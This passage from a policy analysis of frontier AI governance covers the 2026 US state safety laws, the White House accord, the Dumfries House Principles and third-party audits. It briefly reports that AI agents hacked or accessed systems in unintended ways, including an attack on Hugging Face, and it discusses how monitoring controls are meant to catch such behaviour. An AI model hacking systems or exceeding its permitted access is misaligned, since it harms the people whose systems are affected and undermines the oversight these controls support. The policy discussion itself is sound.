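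A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days under the law to publish the new version and a justification. This is a real improvement on a bare pledge, but it lets the company act on a change before explaining it. A company could raise a danger threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that would have failed the old threshold, and still meet the deadline by publishing its reasons four weeks later. The law also doesn't require an itemised list of changes, so one general justification might cover a revision that weakens dozens of commitments.

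A single fine is at most 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. A company would probably worry more about bad publicity, or about the use of a finding against it in another lawsuit.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law closely. New York will have its own oversight office, a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents (California generally allows 15 days) and fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations. But the amendments removed a much stronger rule that legislators had passed in June 2025, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

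Illinois's SB 315, unlike the other two, requires annual audits. These begin in 2028, so no company will have to produce one for at least another year.

State laws also face opposition from the federal government. An executive order of December 2025 set up a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court (Payne, 2025, *White House Executive Order*). A leaked draft had named California's AI law as a possible conflict with federal policy, but the final order named only a Colorado rule. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so companies still have to comply unless a court or Congress intervenes.

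### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. The accord begins by stating that every company "is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company therefore keeps its own standards, and the four controls that follow are mostly about whether the company applies them.

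The first control is a promise of "robust internal controls" to monitor models during training and deployment. The text doesn't define "robust", and it gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats only as examples of what to monitor. It is more definite about their purpose, which is to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Infosecurity Magazine notes that three of the signatories had recently disclosed incidents of roughly this kind. On a strict reading, another such incident would break the promise, but a company could reply that it had promised only to have controls, and had them.

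The company must also "empower" an internal team to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems. The text doesn't specify whether this team can stop a training run or a launch. A team that can only write to the executive in charge of a launch will have much less influence than one whose approval the launch needs.

The third control is an independent auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". This wording lets the company set the standard. If Tarn intends its monitoring system to read 1 percent of what its AI agents do, the auditor could truthfully report that a system reading 1 percent is operating as intended. The company also does not promise to publish what the auditor finds.

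Finally, the accord requires an independent board committee to oversee this work, receive reports from the internal team and the auditor, and ensure that the company fixes the problems they identify. This is probably the accord's most useful addition, because published safety frameworks have the most room to improve in governance. However, the accord sets no deadline for fixes and does not define what makes a committee independent.

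The signatories also promise to meet to develop shared standards. They acknowledge that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and commit to the controls whether or not a law requires them. Unlike the Seoul text, the four controls set no risk threshold and include no promise to stop.

Some follow-through has already happened. Officials met the companies on 3 December 2026 and set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

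- By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for the controls.
- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim to" have its independent board committee meet to review compliance.

LaCasse describes these deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. "Will aim to" is also a weak promise, since a company that tried and failed would have kept it. A company that hires its auditor on the last permitted day will have a month before the board committee's target date, hardly enough for a serious audit, so the committee may be reviewing plans more than results.

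The dates still make the accord easier to judge than it was in September. From 1 January, outsiders can ask each company for the name of its auditor. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) reports that a federal task force, announced on 4 October, is to deliver a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February. The report would be a natural place for the government to record which companies met the deadlines, though nothing obliges it to.

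### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles III brought AI executives together at Dumfries House in Scotland in September 2026. After confidential discussions, the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published ten principles on 4 December in *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). According to the announcement, their aim "is not to prescribe a regulatory system". The headings below come from Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026).

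| Principle | What the heading leaves open |
|---|---|
| AI is an essential engine of human progress | Everything, since this is a belief and not a duty |
| Prudence at the frontier is common sense | How much caution is enough, and who decides |
| AI must serve human beings and the environment | What to do when the two conflict |
| Power carries responsibility and should not be unaccountable | To whom a company must answer |
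| Human accountability must hold where stakes are ultimate | Which decisions count |
| The principles apply to the physical world as well as the digital | Which duties apply to a robot or a data centre |
| AI should be safe, honest, and transparent by design | How anyone would test for this |
| The benefits of AI and its burdens should be shared fairly | What is fair, and who pays |
| AI can and should expand opportunities for fulfilling work | Whether a company must do anything about lost jobs |
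| AI can and should expand the benefits of education | Who provides this, and for whom |

The text under the document's headings is more specific. According to Thesis9, the document calls for a way to appeal to a human whenever AI plays a part in the most serious decisions in fields such as health, justice, education and security. This is specific enough to check, for example by looking at whether a hospital's software offers such an appeal. But the hospital may have more control over that than the company that built the model.

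Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that, under the document, red lines on severe risks (bioweapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems) should require international agreement, so developers don't promise a threshold of their own. The Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) describes a separate British plan for a global agreement on AI, which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants leaders to ratify at the G20 summit in November 2027.

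It is unclear whether any company has signed the principles. LaCasse calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories, but Freedom Bunker reports that the companies helped draft the text and agreed to it without formally signing. If Freedom Bunker is right, they have not taken even the first step of uptake. The principles also have no reporting requirement. No follow-through has emerged, but the principles were published too recently for that to mean much.

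### What an outside reviewer needs to see

An auditor who reads only public documents can add very little. In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that an independent party assess whether a company is following its own framework. A company arranging such a review must decide who conducts it, what information the reviewer can use, how to judge compliance, what to publish, how the findings affect development and release, and when reviews take place. For each decision, Homewood and colleagues suggest a minimal option and more demanding ones.

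If Tarn commissioned a review of a framework that requires a biological test before each sale, the reviewer would need much more than the final test report.

| Tarn's promise | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|
| To test every model before sale | A complete list of models and versions, with dated test and release records |
| Not to sell a model above the threshold | Raw scores, the conditions of each test, and any results left out of the final report |
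| To have outside experts attack its filters | The experts' unedited findings, and proof that the filters they attacked are the ones in use |
| To consider the results before approving a launch | Minutes of the decision, and private interviews with staff who objected |
| To apply the same rules to internal models | Records of computing use, which could reveal a model missing from the list |

The reviewer must also choose what to examine. If Tarn released 20 model versions in a year and skipped the test on two of them, a reviewer who picked five versions at random would have about a 45 percent chance of finding a skipped test. Examining ten would raise the chance to 76 percent. If Tarn picked the versions, it could reduce the chance to zero by leaving out the two it hadn't tested.

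Access of this kind could settle some factual disputes, such as whether OpenAI broke its own 30-minute rule on alerts in September 2026. A reviewer could use the logs to see what priority the alert had and what staff concluded about it. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex would be harder to settle, because a reviewer could examine OpenAI's evidence about the model's autonomy but would also need authority to interpret an ambiguous rule.

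A company can pass a compliance review by following a weak framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader audit that would also compare the company's practices with regulations and industry best practices. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, including systems it uses only internally, and could choose their own measures. They might see model internals, training processes, governance records and how the company allocates its computing power. The most sensitive material could stay on the company's premises, where a few auditors would read it under a strict confidentiality agreement.

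The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of current practice. As a near-term goal for the leading developers, they recommend level 2, where auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's statements. At level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, so even a good audit in 2027 could fail to detect that a company was deliberately misleading its auditors.

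An audit can also go out of date within days, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. A new release or a serious incident would prompt a fresh review. The White House accord requires an outside auditor, but either this kind of continuing review or a single short visit each year could meet that requirement.

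Companies worry about the drawbacks of reviews, which Homewood and colleagues acknowledge can create security risks, cost money and damage a company's reputation. The bigger problem for outsiders is that the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. Brundage and colleagues suggest standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a body that audits the auditors.

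These are proposals, and nobody has yet shown that such audits change how AI companies behave. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for organisations that assess AI systems and could benefit from more demand for audits. In the chemical industry, compulsory certification had no clear effect on accidents, and there is only some evidence that it lowered pollution. An audit's effect probably depends heavily on what happens after a bad finding. The finding may change nothing if it is only filed, but it affects conduct directly if it delays a launch until Tarn has run the missing test.

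### The case for voluntary rules

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the White House accord a good basis for governing AI. It argues that voluntary rules can adapt as models change, while legislators may choose the wrong technical requirements in advance and hold back innovation. Companies can pick an expert auditor without waiting for the government to license one. An audit might also find a faulty process before it harms anyone.

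The accord's timetable supports the argument about speed. Six companies are due to hire auditors about three months after signing it, at least a year before Illinois's first compulsory audits. But hiring an auditor is only the first step, and a company under the accord has more freedom to limit what the audit covers.

Cato also argues that although companies join the accord voluntarily, their public promises give the government something to enforce. American consumer law prohibits deceptive business practices, so the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against a company that publicly promised controls and didn't have them.

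FTC enforcement would be a good answer to the worry about penalties if the promises were precise. The FTC could fairly easily show that a company had no auditor on 1 January after announcing that it had one, but it would struggle to show that a company's controls were not "robust". It also has to choose to bring a case. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors, but not the FTC, as Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (2026).

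Cato objects that a new developer that never signed the accord has made no promise to enforce, and that small companies had no say in rules that courts might later treat as the industry standard. It also objects that the accord doesn't specify whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, or what sanctions the government could use. Cato fears that officials could punish companies arbitrarily, for example through export controls. Vague voluntary rules can therefore give too much discretion to the government as well as to companies.

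Other critics want companies to pay for the harm they cause. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, argues that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the competition between developers can reduce the risks. A company can be liable even if it has made no pledge. A class action against OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, for example, relies on a computer-misuse law and not on the company's safety pledges. But a court can usually act only after somebody has suffered harm, so liability is of little help when the harm is a catastrophe.

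### Whether pledges delay law or prepare it

The 2023 White House commitments were supposed to lead to law. The White House described them as "designed to advance a generative AI legal and policy regime". More than three years later, Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI safety.

In an economic model by Maxwell and colleagues, firms do just enough voluntarily that campaigning for a law is not worth the cost. The events of 2026 partly fit this model. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes. The executive order of December 2025 called for a federal standard that would override many state laws. If Congress adopted a weak version of such a standard and left frontier safety to the accord, companies could end up with fewer binding duties than they have now.

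The British government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the most advanced AI developers, but in December 2026 Thesis9 still described binding rules as only a possibility. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, welcomed the Dumfries House Principles but told the BBC that companies can't keep acting as though they alone decide what happens.

None of this proves that the pledges caused the delay. Trump opposed new AI rules before the accord, and Congress was already divided. Duball reports that the speaker of the House blamed the lack of a law on fast-moving technology and "elusive" consensus. Without the accord, there might still have been no law, and no promise of audits either.

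The state laws are the best evidence for the opposite view. California and New York passed their laws after the companies had made their pledges, and both built them around the safety framework, a document that companies had invented and promised to publish. Legislators could see what a framework looked like, and companies could hardly argue that writing one was impossible. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that Britain do the same, with a narrow law that builds on existing voluntary commitments and leaves technical details to specialist bodies.

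Pledges may also have limited what these laws require. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, and the law he signed a year later instead requires companies to publish and follow their own frameworks. New York similarly dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Both final laws stayed much closer to what companies had already agreed to do. The pledges may have made a modest law look sufficient, but company lobbying and fear of driving away business could have produced the same result.

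So a pledge may make a law of some kind more likely but a strict one less likely. The next Congress, which meets in January 2027, could test this. The accord's signatories have written that it may make sense to turn their four controls into law. The accord will look more like preparation for a law if they support a bill that does so, and much more like a way to delay one if they cite the accord as a reason why no bill is necessary.

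### Whether legal duties make frameworks vaguer

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own framework gives it a reason to promise less. Suppose Tarn's framework requires outside experts to test every model for at least three weeks. If the experts stop after 19 days, Tarn has broken California's law. If Tarn had written "for an appropriate period" instead, the attorney general would probably have no case. Consumer law has the same effect, because a vague promise is harder to prove false.

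The fine alone is a weak reason to be vague. If Tarn releases ten models a year and has a 5 percent chance of breaking its precise rule each time, it would average half a violation and at most $500,000 in fines a year. Lawyers may still advise vagueness, since a proven violation could also drive away customers and help people who sue the company.

Some frameworks became vaguer before California's law, SB 53, existed. xAI replaced firm promises with "may" in August 2025, and Google DeepMind removed a numerical example that September, shortly before the governor signed the law. The revisions that Zhu compared don't show a clear change after the law took effect. In the three earlier revisions, by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, between 74 and 94 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. In the four from early 2026, by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft,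 between 38 and 93 percent did. This is weak evidence, because companies may have prepared for the law in advance and there are few revisions to compare.

A law can reduce the incentive to be vague by setting a minimum that applies however a company words its pledge. SB 53 does this only partly, because it requires a company to describe its approach to thresholds but doesn't say how strict or exact the thresholds must be. The EU code is more demanding about how companies assess risk, and a company that stays out of the code still has duties under the Act. Auditors could also report on both how precise a framework is and whether the company followed it. Tarn would then gain much less by replacing "three weeks" with "an appropriate period", because the auditor could report that nobody can tell whether Tarn is keeping its promise.
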